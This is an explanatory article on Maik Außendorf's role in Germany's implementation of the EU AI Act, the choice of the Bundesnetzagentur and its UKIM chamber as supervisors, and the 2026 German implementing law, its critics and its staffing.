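# Maik Außendorf on implementing the EU AI Act in Germany and choosing its supervisory authority

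## What did the AI Act leave Germany to decide, and what was Außendorf's role?

Maik Außendorf is a German politician of the Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from October 2021 to March 2025. He was his parliamentary group's spokesperson on digital policy. In those years the European Union adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known in German as the KI-Verordnung, and Germany began to work out which public bodies should enforce it. Germany gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways. The German law assigning this role came into force in July 2026, sixteen months after Außendorf left parliament.

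### How the Act works

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and authorities directly, without needing a national law. A firm in Cologne that ranks job applicants with software has to follow the same text as a firm in Lisbon. The German implementing bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), estimates zero compliance costs for firms and citizens because all their duties already come from the Act.

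Those duties depend on what people use an AI system for. The Act bans a short list of practices outright, among them social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. Below the bans come high-risk AI systems, which carry most of the paperwork. A system can land in this category in two ways:

- It serves one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, grading students, assessing creditworthiness, or helping police and migration officials.
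- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside safety check under them. Many medical devices and some machines are examples.

Providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, must manage risks, document how the system works, check their training data and make human oversight possible. Before sale, they must show that the system meets the requirements. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes, among others, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or its output. The Act places almost no requirements on most other software, such as spam filters.

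The Act also divides supervision between the European Commission and the member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. National authorities supervise AI systems, the finished applications that somebody sells or uses. If a German bank builds a credit-scoring tool on an American model, the Commission supervises the model and a German authority supervises the tool. When one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office also has powers over the system. But broadly, Germany had to decide only who would supervise applications, not who would supervise the big model developers.

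### What each member state had to do

Every member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority by 2 August 2025, according to the German federal government's bill. One of the market surveillance authorities also had to serve as the single point of contact for the Act.

Market surveillance, a term from product safety law, means checking products that are already on sale or in use. A market surveillance authority can demand documents, order corrections, take a system off the market and impose fines. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an independent testing organisation before anyone may sell them, and the notifying authority approves and monitors those organisations. The single point of contact is the body that the Commission, other countries' authorities and the public can contact.

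Each state also had to write its own rules on penalties. The Act caps fines at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and at €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches. Each state could decide whether to fine public authorities at all. Each state also had to provide at least one regulatory sandbox (in German, a Reallabor), alone or jointly with others. A sandbox is a supervised setting in which firms develop and test AI systems with guidance from an authority. The original deadline for providing one was 2 August 2026.

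On paper this leaves a government a lot of room. It could name one authority or thirty, use an existing one or found a new one. In practice the Act fills in a good part of the answer:

- For products that already have a safety regulator, that regulator takes on the AI checks as well, unless the state arranges something else.
- For AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business, the default is the financial supervisor.
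- For high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, border control, the courts and elections, the state must choose either its data protection authorities or another body that meets the same legal conditions, independence above all.

Germany's data protection authorities are a federal commissioner, the BfDI, and separate authorities in the states (Länder). The third of these rules gave them a strong claim, which led to much of the later argument over the choice of supervisor.

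Germany still had a lot to decide. It needed an authority to supervise fields with no obvious regulator, such as hiring software, education and critical infrastructure, and to enforce the bans and transparency duties there. It also needed someone to coordinate the other regulators. Because the German states normally carry out federal law, it had to decide how much of this to centralise. Another question was whether a firm should be able to take its questions to a single office, a one-stop shop, even when several authorities were responsible.

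Germany eventually settled these questions in the KI-MIG, whose full title translates roughly as the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act. Its first paragraph limits the law to the matters the EU AI Act left to Germany: the responsible authorities, measures to support innovation, and fines.

### Außendorf's career and offices

Außendorf, born in 1971, had a technical background directly relevant to the subject. He studied mathematics and computer science in Münster and wrote his diploma thesis on artificial neural networks, according to a speaker profile from the analyst firm KuppingerCole. In *Kandidatur für den Bundestag 2025*, his application to his local party for another candidacy, Außendorf (2024) wrote that his first job was at Siemens in Colombia and that from 1999 he worked for Suse Linux AG, a distributor of the free operating system Linux. From 2004 he co-founded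 and ran IT consulting and software firms that worked with open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse.

Außendorf joined the Greens in 2009 and sat on the town council of Bergisch Gladbach, near Cologne, from 2014 to 2021. After running in 2013 and 2017, he entered the Bundestag in October 2021. He served on the committees on Digital Affairs and Economic Affairs and was his parliamentary group's spokesperson on digital policy.

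In 2024 Außendorf claimed some credit for a revised law on online public services, which gives open-source software priority, and for a law on smart electricity meters, where he had pushed for open and standardised interfaces. Neither law was about AI. His application discussed AI only briefly, in a passage mostly about saving energy and reusing code, where he called transparency, traceability and reliable regulation essential for resource-hungry AI models. He did not name a supervisory authority there.

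A spokesperson presents a parliamentary group's line on a subject and helps negotiate it. Until November 2024 the Greens governed with the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, so Außendorf spoke for part of the governing majority. But he was never a minister, and in Germany ministries usually draft laws of this kind. He could press and object, and he could help amend a bill once it reached his committee, but no bill on the AI Act reached it while he was there.

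Außendorf also sat on the advisory board (Beirat) of the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency that Germany later chose as its supervisory authority. The board has 16 members from the Bundestag and 16 representatives of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The federal government appoints them on the proposal of the two chambers, according to MDWiki's *Federal Network Agency*. Außendorf reportedly joined in 2022. The agency's membership list of 16 January 2025 shows him as a full member, with his party colleague Linda Heitmann as deputy (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). The English version, *Advisory council at the Federal Network Agency* (2025), last modified on 10 February 2025, still lists him.

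The date Außendorf left that seat is less certain. On 15 September 2025 the Greens proposed Michael Kellner and Anna Lührmann as full members of the new board, and did not propose Außendorf even as a deputy (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Beirats bei der Bundesnetzagentur*, 2025). So he left after 10 February 2025, most likely by that autumn.

Außendorf's seat on the board gave him little power. Under German energy law, for example, the board advises the agency on certain reports and may demand information from it (gesetze.legal, *§ 60 EnWG Aufgaben des Beirates*). Giving the agency responsibility for a new field such as AI requires a law. But the seat did let him see the agency up close while its possible role in AI was under discussion.

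Außendorf is no longer in parliament, although some online biographies describe him as a sitting member. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Verzeichnis der Mitglieder des Deutschen Bundestages und Personenverzeichnis* (2026), a register of everyone who has sat in the chamber since 1949, lists him only for the 20th legislative term. The register includes members who joined mid-term, such as Reza Asghari, a Christian Democrat whose seat in the 21st term began on 10 June 2025. If Außendorf had returned to replace a departing colleague, his entry should show it. The register's cut-off is 5 June 2026, six days before the Bundestag voted on the German AI law.

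Außendorf narrowly missed re-election on 23 February 2025 but remained a member of the Bundestag until the new one first met on 25 March (dates from Wikipedia's *21st Bundestag*). The old parliament kept its full powers until then. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2025), Germany's constitutional court, explained in a decision that March that a term ends only when the new Bundestag convenes, so that the country is never without a working parliament.

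Rebecca Lenhard, who entered the Bundestag that same month, succeeded him as digital policy spokesperson, according to *Rebecca Lenhard*, a profile by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Greens. She held the post when the Greens took positions on the government's bill in 2026, so it would be wrong to credit those positions to Außendorf.

### From the Act to the German law

- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
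- **September 2024:** The government presents an outline of how Germany should implement it.
- **November 2024:** The governing coalition collapses.
- **23 February 2025:** Germany elects a new Bundestag. Außendorf narrowly misses a seat.
- **25 March 2025: The new Bundestag meets. Außendorf's time in parliament ends here.**
- **2 August 2025:** The EU's deadline for naming the authorities passes without a German law.
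- **September 2025:** The new digital ministry puts forward a draft law.
- **11 February 2026:** The cabinet adopts the bill. Two days later the Bundesregierung sends it to the Bundesrat as especially urgent.
- **9 March 2026:** Chancellor Friedrich Merz passes the bill to the Bundestag.
- **11 June 2026:** The Bundestag debates the bill and votes on it, on the date announced by Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*.
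- **July 2026:** The Bundesrat approves the law.
- **29 July 2026:** The KI-MIG enters into force, and the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announces that it is taking up its new role immediately.

Außendorf was in office for the early part of this process, up to the outline and the collapse of the coalition. The ministry draft, the bill and the vote came later, under a government of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, with the Greens in opposition.

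Germany was almost a year late with its implementing legislation, which was due by 2 August 2025. The Bundesregierung cited that date in the bill it put to parliament in March 2026, months after the deadline had passed. The early election explains part of the delay but probably not all of it, since the Merz government took office in May 2025 and then needed nine months to get a bill through cabinet. The Act's bans had applied since February 2025, and fines for breaking them became possible that August, but for most of the time since then Germany had no law designating who should impose them.

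### How the EU moved the high-risk dates

While the German bill was going through parliament, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring tools, were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act's other rules. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were to apply from 2 August 2027. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on 24 July, delayed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by a year, to 2 August 2028.

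The lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals that open the European Union's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026). The technical standards that providers use to meet the high-risk requirements were late, as were the national arrangements for supervision and certification, and both delays had made compliance more expensive than expected. The recitals name no country, but the description fits Germany, which had missed its own deadline by months.

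The same regulation changed some of the rules the authorities will enforce. It added a ban aimed at AI systems that generate depictions of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent. It narrowed the term "safety component", so an AI function that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not make that product high-risk. It also softened firms' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI into a duty to take measures that promote this understanding.

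The Bundesnetzagentur gained its powers four days before most of the Act began to apply. At first, its job was to supervise the bans and transparency duties in its own fields. Under the new dates, its checks on high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education could not begin until December 2027.

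## What has Außendorf said about enforcing the AI Act?

Außendorf's main statement on enforcing the AI Act is a letter to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. He and five other Green members of the Bundestag signed it on 12 July 2024, the day the EU published the final text of the Act. The European Parliament was due to vote on von der Leyen's second term within days, and the six wanted to influence what her next Commission would do. The letter, *Digitalpolitische Prioritäten der nächsten Europäischen Kommission* (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2024), covers digital policy as a whole, including encryption, fibre networks and online advertising, and only a few paragraphs deal with the AI Act.

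Those paragraphs are about EU bodies and name no German authority. The German government presented its own outline for implementing the Act only two months later.

The letter came from the Green parliamentary group's working group on digital policy. Tabea Rößner, who chaired the Bundestag's digital committee, signed first. Außendorf signed second, as digital policy spokesperson, followed by Tobias Bacherle, Konstantin von Notz, Misbah Khan and Renate Künast. Außendorf's signature indicates that he supported the proposals, but the letter does not show which parts he drafted, if any.

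### Coordinated enforcement, protected from politics

The six praised the Commission's digital department, DG Connect, for its work on the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restrains the largest technology companies. They argued that well-coordinated enforcement would get the most out of the new rules and keep supervision from fragmenting. They welcomed the important enforcement powers that already existed at EU level.

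This argument fits the DMA and the DSA better than the AI Act. The Commission alone enforces the DMA, and it supervises the largest platforms under the DSA. Under the AI Act, national authorities in 27 countries check most applications. Two of those authorities could judge the same hiring tool differently, and a stronger Commission department would not by itself prevent that. The six did not say how national authorities should coordinate under the AI Act.

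The Commission is a political body that proposes laws and negotiates with governments, but it also investigates and fines companies, so a commissioner could find an investigation inconvenient for reasons unrelated to the case. The signatories were especially worried that political forces that might erode or politicise legal procedures were growing stronger. They saw the greatest danger in enforcement of the DSA, because it can affect what people are allowed to say online.

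At a minimum, they wanted the Commission's specific investigations, such as those already open under the DSA and DMA, to stay free of political interference. There were no AI Act investigations to protect yet, as the Act entered into force only that August. But the six included AI regulation in the reorganisation they proposed:

- **A new department.** The Commission would set up a Directorate-General for digital affairs during the coming term. It would combine AI regulation with IT security, data policy and media policy, under internal rules that gave it as much independence from politics as possible.
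- **A chief enforcement officer.** This official would keep enforcement of the many new digital laws consistent and, if necessary, stand up to the Commission's political leadership. The model was a post that already existed in the Commission's trade department.
- **An independent EU digital agency.** In the longer run, the agency would take over the powers that most affect fundamental rights.

The order makes practical sense because the Commission can reorganise its own departments, but a new agency with enforcement powers needs EU legislation. The weak point is the enforcement officer, who would work for the Commission but might have to resist its leaders, under internal rules the Commission could later change. An outside agency would solve much of this problem, but the six gave no date for it and did not specify which powers under the AI Act it should take over.

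They also expected the new department to give companies and civil society one central contact. Germany later discussed a similar one-stop shop, but their proposal was for Brussels. In July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur became Germany's single point of contact for the Act and its contact for complaints. The letter does not show whether Außendorf wanted the agency to have either role.

### Labels for AI-generated content

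The letter's most specific demand on the AI Act was for firm enforcement of the duties to label content that AI has generated or manipulated, such as a faked video of a politician. The six cited Article 52, the number from an earlier draft, but the duty is in Article 50 of the final text.

They also cited a provision of the DSA, which covers the platforms that spread deepfakes, while the AI Act puts duties on those who make AI systems or use them to produce deepfakes. The DSA lists clear marking of deepfakes among the steps the largest platforms may have to take against risks to society.

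The signatories argued that the labelling duties would work only with a uniform standard across borders, which they called urgent. An image generator can hide a watermark in its pictures, but a platform can warn its users only if its software recognises that watermark. If every company used a different method, platforms would miss many labels. The six wanted the EU to agree on a standard with international partners soon, for example in the G7, and to seek worldwide recognition later.

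The labelling duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Netzpolitik, a German news site on digital rights, summarised the new rules in *Schlagwort*, its index of articles on AI, under a headline about "deceptive transparency". It wrote that many people welcomed the labels and watermarks, but that the approach still had gaps.

This demand is the one in the letter closest to the German supervisor's work, although Germany had not designated a supervisor when Außendorf signed.

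### Support for European AI

Außendorf and his colleagues warned that the United States and China dominated AI development and that a few large technology firms were gaining even more power as a result. They did not treat enforcing the AI Act as a substitute for helping European companies, and they proposed two responses that did not rely on the Act.

One was competition law. The DMA puts special duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. These duties apply to listed services such as search engines and app stores. The six wanted the Commission to develop the law so that it could also cover gatekeepers' AI systems. They also wanted it to quickly bring foundation models, the large general models that others build on, under the law.

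The other was public infrastructure. They asked for European computing and cloud capacity based on open-source software, and for support for training language models in all European languages, with open code and free licences. They wanted free and fair access for public authorities and non-governmental organisations, and attractive terms for businesses, above all start-ups and smaller firms. They credited von der Leyen with an early start through the EU's joint supercomputing programme and wanted her to expand it.

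Their conditions were that the models be diverse, free of prejudice and legally safe to use. Freedom from prejudice is very hard to achieve, since language models learn biases from human writing. The six did not say how to measure it, or what would happen to a publicly funded model that fell short.

This is the letter's main proposal on innovation, and it would give start-ups computing power and models to build with. The letter does not mention regulatory sandboxes. For sector-specific measures, the signatories referred von der Leyen to recommendations their parliamentary group wrote for its "Shaping AI" conference in April 2024.

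The passages on open source are probably closest to Außendorf's own interests. He had built his companies on open-source software, and in February 2024 his website carried a piece whose title called it an important lever for economic recovery. The letter also argues on economic grounds that Europe should stop paying very high licence fees to a handful of corporations every year and strengthen smaller firms instead.

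The six also cited a forecast by the International Energy Agency that AI and cryptocurrencies would within two years add as much electricity demand as another industrialised country. They called for a Digital Sustainability Act and for systematic records of how much energy AI uses. Außendorf made the same link between AI and energy in his 2024 application to stand again, where he also briefly called for reliable regulation without specifying who should do the regulating. Because he wrote the application in his own name, that call is better evidence of his personal view than the letter is.

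### Which views can be attributed to him

Rößner was the more visible Green voice in the parliamentary debates on the AI Act. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), which summarises a plenary debate on 13 October 2023, quotes her as calling demands for deregulation "anachronistic". She argued that common rules give companies legal certainty and a level playing field. The other Green in the summary is Franziska Brantner, who spoke for the government as a state secretary in the economics ministry.

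Rößner spoke for the Greens again on 8 November 2023, when the digital committee debated a Left party motion calling on the government to name a national AI authority and set aside money for it straight away. Parsa Marvi, a Social Democrat, replied that this was premature because nobody could design or fund the authority properly before the content of the Act was final. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), Rößner said that the Greens had a similar view of the motion. She then discussed other matters, including labelling, a register of AI used in public administration, and her objection to classing all foundation models as high-risk, but did not comment on the authority herself. The debate is therefore only indirect evidence of the Greens' view on when Germany should choose a supervisor, and even weaker evidence of Außendorf's.

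Außendorf was a full member of the committee at the time. A week later, when it took up a Christian Democratic motion on the AI Act, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023) listed Leon Eckert as a member instead of him. Außendorf was back on the list by 15 May 2024, when the committee questioned experts about the choices the Act left to Germany. This was the most relevant hearing of his time in office. Rößner, who chaired it, called in her opening remarks for legal certainty and little bureaucracy for companies, together with an effective supervisor that would fit in with Germany's existing oversight of digital rules, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). Außendorf's membership of the committee does not show that he shared her views.

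The sources consulted contain no statement by Außendorf alone on the Bundesnetzagentur as AI supervisor, the draft German law, the supervisor's staffing or regulatory sandboxes. He may well have given his views on all of them within the coalition, where much of the negotiation is private.

The letter's principles do not settle the German dispute, so they do not show which authority he prefers. Someone worried most about fragmented supervision could use the letter to argue for one federal authority, such as the Bundesnetzagentur, but its passages on political independence could equally support the data protection authorities, whose independence EU law guarantees.

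In the letter, the six wanted better coordination and more resources for data protection authorities, at both European and national level. They were writing about the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which they wanted enforced more consistently without weakening its substance. They did not propose giving these authorities any role under the AI Act.

The Greens later took a detailed position on German implementation in a motion of 21 October 2025, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025). Außendorf had already left parliament and did not sign it. Von Notz signed both the motion and the 2024 letter, but that does not show whether Außendorf agreed with the motion.

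## Why was the Bundesnetzagentur chosen, and what did critics object to?

Four federal authorities were in the running when the Bundestag's digital committee, with Außendorf as a full member, heard experts on the AI Act on 15 May 2024. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the Free Democrats listed them at the hearing, according to the Bundestag's transcript:

- the Bundeskartellamt, the cartel office, which enforces competition law
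- the BSI, the federal office for IT security
- the BfDI, the federal data protection commissioner
- the Bundesnetzagentur

He asked Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German start-up association which of the four suited the job best. She would not choose, but she wanted one contact point and quick decisions, and she worried about firms getting stuck between authorities that disagreed. Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, also left the choice to the politicians. She called the Bundesnetzagentur the more conventional option, but thought the data protection authorities could also do the job if they hired people who knew product testing.

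Several experts agreed that supervision should be as centralized as possible. Fetic added that Germany did not have time to set up a new authority.

### The case for the Bundesnetzagentur

Robert Kilian, a board member of Germany's AI industry association, wanted the same standard of supervision everywhere in the country. He pointed to data protection, where state authorities enforce the same EU law with different intensity. Founders had told him they dealt with the authorities much more in Berlin or Hamburg than in Munich. He proposed putting AI supervision into an existing federal authority, with a task force so that state and sector regulators would interpret the Act the same way.

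This evidence is anecdotal, and it would support choosing any federal authority. Kilian offered the Bundesnetzagentur only as an example, and said the choice should depend on which authority had the expertise and wanted the task. He runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome.

Lina Ehrig of the vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, supported the Bundesnetzagentur because of its work under the EU's Digital Services Act. It already coordinated state regulators and data protection authorities and was setting up a complaints system, and AI supervision needs both the coordination and the complaints system. Her support matters because she spoke for consumers, who might have been expected to prefer the data protection authorities.

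Ehrig also wanted one office to be in charge of a consumer's complaint from start to finish, to avoid what she called "ping-pong" between authorities. The final law only partly meets this demand. Anyone can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, but if another authority is responsible, the agency passes the complaint on and tells the person where it went.

*Nationale KI-Aufsicht* (Martini and Botta 2024), the most systematic comparison, rated the four candidates on five criteria. Two legal scholars in Speyer wrote the study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation.

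| Criterion | Cartel office | BSI | BfDI | Bundesnetzagentur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Experience promoting innovation | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Already works across sectors | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Experience with product safety | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Experience approving certification bodies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cartel office and the BSI were ruled out because they lacked the independence the Act requires. The BfDI and the Bundesnetzagentur differ in only two ratings, with the BfDI more independent and the Bundesnetzagentur having more expertise in product safety. The ratings therefore do not settle the choice between them, which depends on whether one sees AI supervision mainly as a way to protect rights or as a branch of product regulation.

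Martini and Botta recommended the Bundesnetzagentur, provided the federal government wanted to treat AI supervision as product and economic regulation, separate from data protection. They thought the agency's structure offered the best chance of balancing openness to innovation with responsibility for its effects. But they considered it essential to make the agency more independent first.

### The case for the data protection authorities

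The data protection authorities had put themselves forward for the role, as Rößner noted at the hearing. None of the eight invited experts worked for one of them, so others made most of their case.

Part of the objection concerns expertise in fundamental rights. Fetic described AI as a "sociotechnical" product, meaning that its risks come from how people and institutions use it as well as from the technology. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants can work as its makers intended and still discriminate. The Act therefore requires supervisors to understand fundamental rights. Data protection authorities deal with these rights every day, while the Bundesnetzagentur would have to hire people with that expertise.

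The text of the Act also supported the case for the data protection authorities, since it names them as an option for supervising AI in policing, the courts and similar uses. Fetic thought Germany should use them for AI in the justice system, and perhaps across the public sector, because they knew the field so well.

Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, opposed giving them the job. He believed it would make Germany less competitive, and said companies still had no legal certainty about data protection because the states applied the rules differently.

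Martini and Botta argued that the BfDI could not combine AI and data protection supervision under current law, because the state commissioners supervise most private companies' data processing. A firm would still face two authorities. They also saw a possible conflict of interest, since an AI supervisor must also promote innovation, which could clash with a data protection authority's duty to defend people's personal data.

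Neither objection quite shows that the Bundesnetzagentur is better. A company that answers to the Bundesnetzagentur for its AI still answers to a state commissioner for its data. The agency also has a similar conflict, because it advises firms and can fine them. To address this, Büttner-Thiel suggested separate teams for advice and for checks.

### The constitutional dispute

Germany's states generally carry out federal law, but Article 87(3) of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, allows the federation to set up a central authority for matters on which it can legislate. The experts disagreed about how broadly this exception applies.

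David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, told the committee that Article 87(3) was enough to let the federation handle all supervision without the states. The federation can make laws on the economy, and he saw the AI Act as product safety law aimed mainly at the companies that provide AI systems.

Martini and Botta's study concluded instead that full centralisation would need a constitutional amendment or a state treaty (Staatsvertrag). Roth-Isigkeit said the disagreement with Martini was about state authorities that use AI themselves. If a federal agency supervises all AI, it also supervises the AI software used by a state's police or schools. Martini thought this required a treaty, while Roth-Isigkeit did not think federal supervision necessarily extended that far.

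Martini's worry seems well founded on this point. The Act puts duties on users of high-risk systems as well as makers, and many users are state bodies. Enforcing a state police force's duties is hard without supervising that force.

Germany's final law leaves supervision of AI in state bodies to authorities that each state designates, so it needs neither an amendment nor a treaty.

But this compromise also has a constitutional problem. Roth-Isigkeit warned that a federal AI competence centre working with state authorities would be unlawful mixed administration, because the constitution keeps federal and state administration apart. The law now provides for such a centre, the KoKIVO, at the Bundesnetzagentur. It can advise and coordinate state authorities but cannot give them orders. That probably makes the arrangement easier to defend, although Roth-Isigkeit made no exception for a centre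 that only advises. It also means that nobody can force the sixteen states to interpret the Act uniformly, and Kilian wanted a federal authority mainly to ensure uniform interpretation.

### How the final law divides the work

The final text appeared on 28 July 2026 in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority for everything the law does not give to someone else. The exceptions are large:

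- **Regulated products and finance:** Germany kept the Act's defaults, so the existing product safety authorities and BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, check AI in their own fields.
- **Sensitive state uses:** UKIM, an independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, covers high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration, border control, the courts and elections.
- **State bodies and media:** Authorities designated by the states cover AI used by state and local government, and by media companies for journalism or advertising.

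The unsuccessful candidates received smaller roles. The BSI is the notifying authority for biometric systems until Germany names a supervisor under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Market surveillance authorities must involve the data protection authorities and the cartel office whenever a case touches their fields.

A further exception protects the finance ministry. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a federal finance authority of breaking the AI Act with its tax administration software, the agency needs the ministry's agreement before using its enforcement powers. If they do not agree by the agency's deadline, the ministry takes over the case and supervises its own branch of government, which is hard to reconcile with independent supervision.

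Three examples show how the division works in practice.

If a private company uses a program to rank job applicants, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible because no exception applies. A rejected applicant can complain there, and the agency must involve the data protection authority if the case concerns personal data. If the Act entitles the applicant to an explanation of the decision and the company fails to give one, the company risks a fine of up to €50,000. If a city government uses the same program, the authority designated by the city's state is responsible for the city's use of it, and nobody can fine the city because the law rules out fines against public bodies.

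BaFin is responsible when a bank scores borrowers with AI, even for the largest banks, whose general supervisor is the European Central Bank. If an independent mortgage broker uses a similar tool, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible. A bank that challenges a BaFin order must obey it while the case is pending.

If the federal police use software to compare a face from security footage with a database, UKIM supervises the system, but if a state police force does so, the authority designated by that state is responsible. Since the states do most of Germany's policing, much police use of AI will fall outside UKIM's control. A private manufacturer selling the software to a state force would apparently still answer to UKIM, so the maker and the user of one system could have different supervisors.

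UKIM also has no say over whether the police met the legal conditions for ordering a particular search. It checks the system, while other bodies, such as courts, must control how the system is used in individual cases. Before UKIM acts against a police force, it must let the authority that oversees that force comment. It can skip this step in an emergency with other public bodies, but not with law enforcement.

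The Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right opposition party, counted six federal and sixteen state authorities in this structure and called it bureaucratic. The count may overstate the burden on any one company, since most will deal with only one or two of these authorities. But the examples show that the responsible authority can depend on who uses the software, even when the software is the same. Germany has one office for questions and complaints, but supervision is divided among several authorities.

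### UKIM and its critics

UKIM's members are the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, who chairs it, and the agency's two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority. The law describes the chamber as completely independent and forbids it to seek or accept instructions. Agency staff answer only to the chamber's members while working for it. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, and its first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027.

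The UKIM chamber covers the uses for which the AI Act named data protection authorities as possible supervisors. Critics could therefore object that Germany passed over bodies with secure independence and long experience with the police, and then built a substitute inside an economic regulator. The Act permits a substitute, so the legal question is whether UKIM meets the same conditions as the data protection authorities.

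Die Linke, a left-wing opposition party, objected that the same people run the Bundesnetzagentur and its chamber, UKIM, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The Greens, by then without Außendorf in parliament, wanted to move UKIM into an independent office modelled on the one for digital services. They also wanted data protection authorities to write binding guidelines for the market surveillance authorities. Under the law as passed, the market surveillance authorities have to involve the data protection authorities but do not have to follow their advice.

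The governing parties defended the structure mainly as efficient. The Christian Democrats said that it pooled expertise and used existing bodies instead of creating new bureaucracy. That is a fair argument for choosing the Bundesnetzagentur as the general supervisor, but it does not answer the objection to UKIM, because the data protection authorities also already existed. The committee report contains no reply from either governing party on the shared leadership.

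The best answer to these objections is the ban on instructions, which makes it illegal for a minister to tell UKIM to drop a case against the federal police. But the ban protects UKIM less from subtler pressure. UKIM relies on the Bundesnetzagentur's staff and money, whereas Fetic had said that an independent supervisor should ideally have its own budget. Its members also still run the Bundesnetzagentur, which Martini and Botta had rated as only partly independent. Whether this matters will probably become clear only when UKIM has to decide a case that embarrasses the government.

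### What the Bundestag changed in June 2026

Parliament had the chance to revise the structure. On 23 March 2026, its digital committee heard evidence from Bundesnetzagentur president Klaus Müller, federal data protection commissioner Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider and Martini's co-author, Botta. Botta (2026) welcomed the aim of lean supervision, with enforcement as uniform as a federal state allows, but found that the bill still had defects under EU law and left important gaps.

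On 10 June the committee recommended the bill with amendments. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for it, the AfD and the Greens voted against, and Die Linke abstained. The amendments did not change the basic division of powers, UKIM's membership or UKIM's guarantee of independence, so the final law matches the government's bill on the central dispute.

Most of the changes to the structure were practical. The committee clarified that insurance, investment and mortgage brokers come under the Bundesnetzagentur, not a financial supervisor. It required the agency to publish the other authorities' contact details, and it wrote into the law that the complaints system must be accessible and easy to use. It also provided for a committee in which federal and state authorities can discuss actual cases, though their agreements there are not binding. In an accompanying resolution, it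 said that Germany should continue to pursue a one-stop shop, which implies that the law does not create one.

The most important addition requires the government to complete a first evaluation of the structure within 18 months of the law's entry into force, by late January 2028, and a fuller one within three years, by late July 2029. The government must report both results to the Bundestag and include the data protection authorities in the process.

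The first evaluation will come less than two months after the duties for uses such as hiring and policing take effect, because the EU postponed those duties to December 2027. By then the government can find out whether the authorities cooperate and whether complaints reach the right office, but it can hardly judge whether the authorities supervise high-risk AI well.

The government will have more evidence to draw on in the 2029 evaluation. It must consider the views of companies, consumer groups, trade unions and the authorities, and assess whether supervision is effective, friendly to innovation and low in bureaucracy. The law does not list UKIM's independence among the points to examine, but the government can still examine it.

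## Did the supervisor get enough staff and money, and can it also support innovation?

The Bundesnetzagentur is due to get 45 posts for its work under the AI Act, but the Bundestag did not fund them when it passed the KI-MIG on 11 June 2026. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann et al., 2026), the budget committee's report on the bill, left the details to the federal budgets of the coming years. The 45 posts are therefore an estimate of what the work needs, and the agency can fill only those that the budgets fund.

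### The planned posts and budget

In its March 2026 bill, the federal government estimated that the agency needed 33.2 posts for specialist tasks, which would cost about €3.68 million a year in staff costs. The digital committee then gave the agency extra work, including a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, and the estimate rose.

| Bundesnetzagentur | Government's bill | After the committee's changes |
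|---|---|---|
| Posts for specialist tasks | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Staff costs per year | €3.678 million | €3.889 million |
| Material costs linked to staff, per year | €1.137 million | €1.206 million |
| Overheads per year | €1.416 million | €1.498 million |
| Other running costs per year | €6.3 million | €6.5 million |
| One-off costs | €3 million | €7 million |

The overheads include another 9.8 posts for general administration, which brings the total to 45. The other running costs are mainly for IT, a regulatory sandbox and a connection to the EU's database of AI systems. Altogether the agency would spend about €13.1 million a year, plus the one-off costs. The digital ministry should cover this from its own section of the budget, so AI supervision will probably have to compete with the ministry's other projects for money.

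Other federal bodies need staff too. Schäfer and colleagues list 13 posts for the BSI, five for the federal institute for occupational safety and eight for ZITiS, which develops technology for the security agencies. The BfDI would get about €1 million a year.

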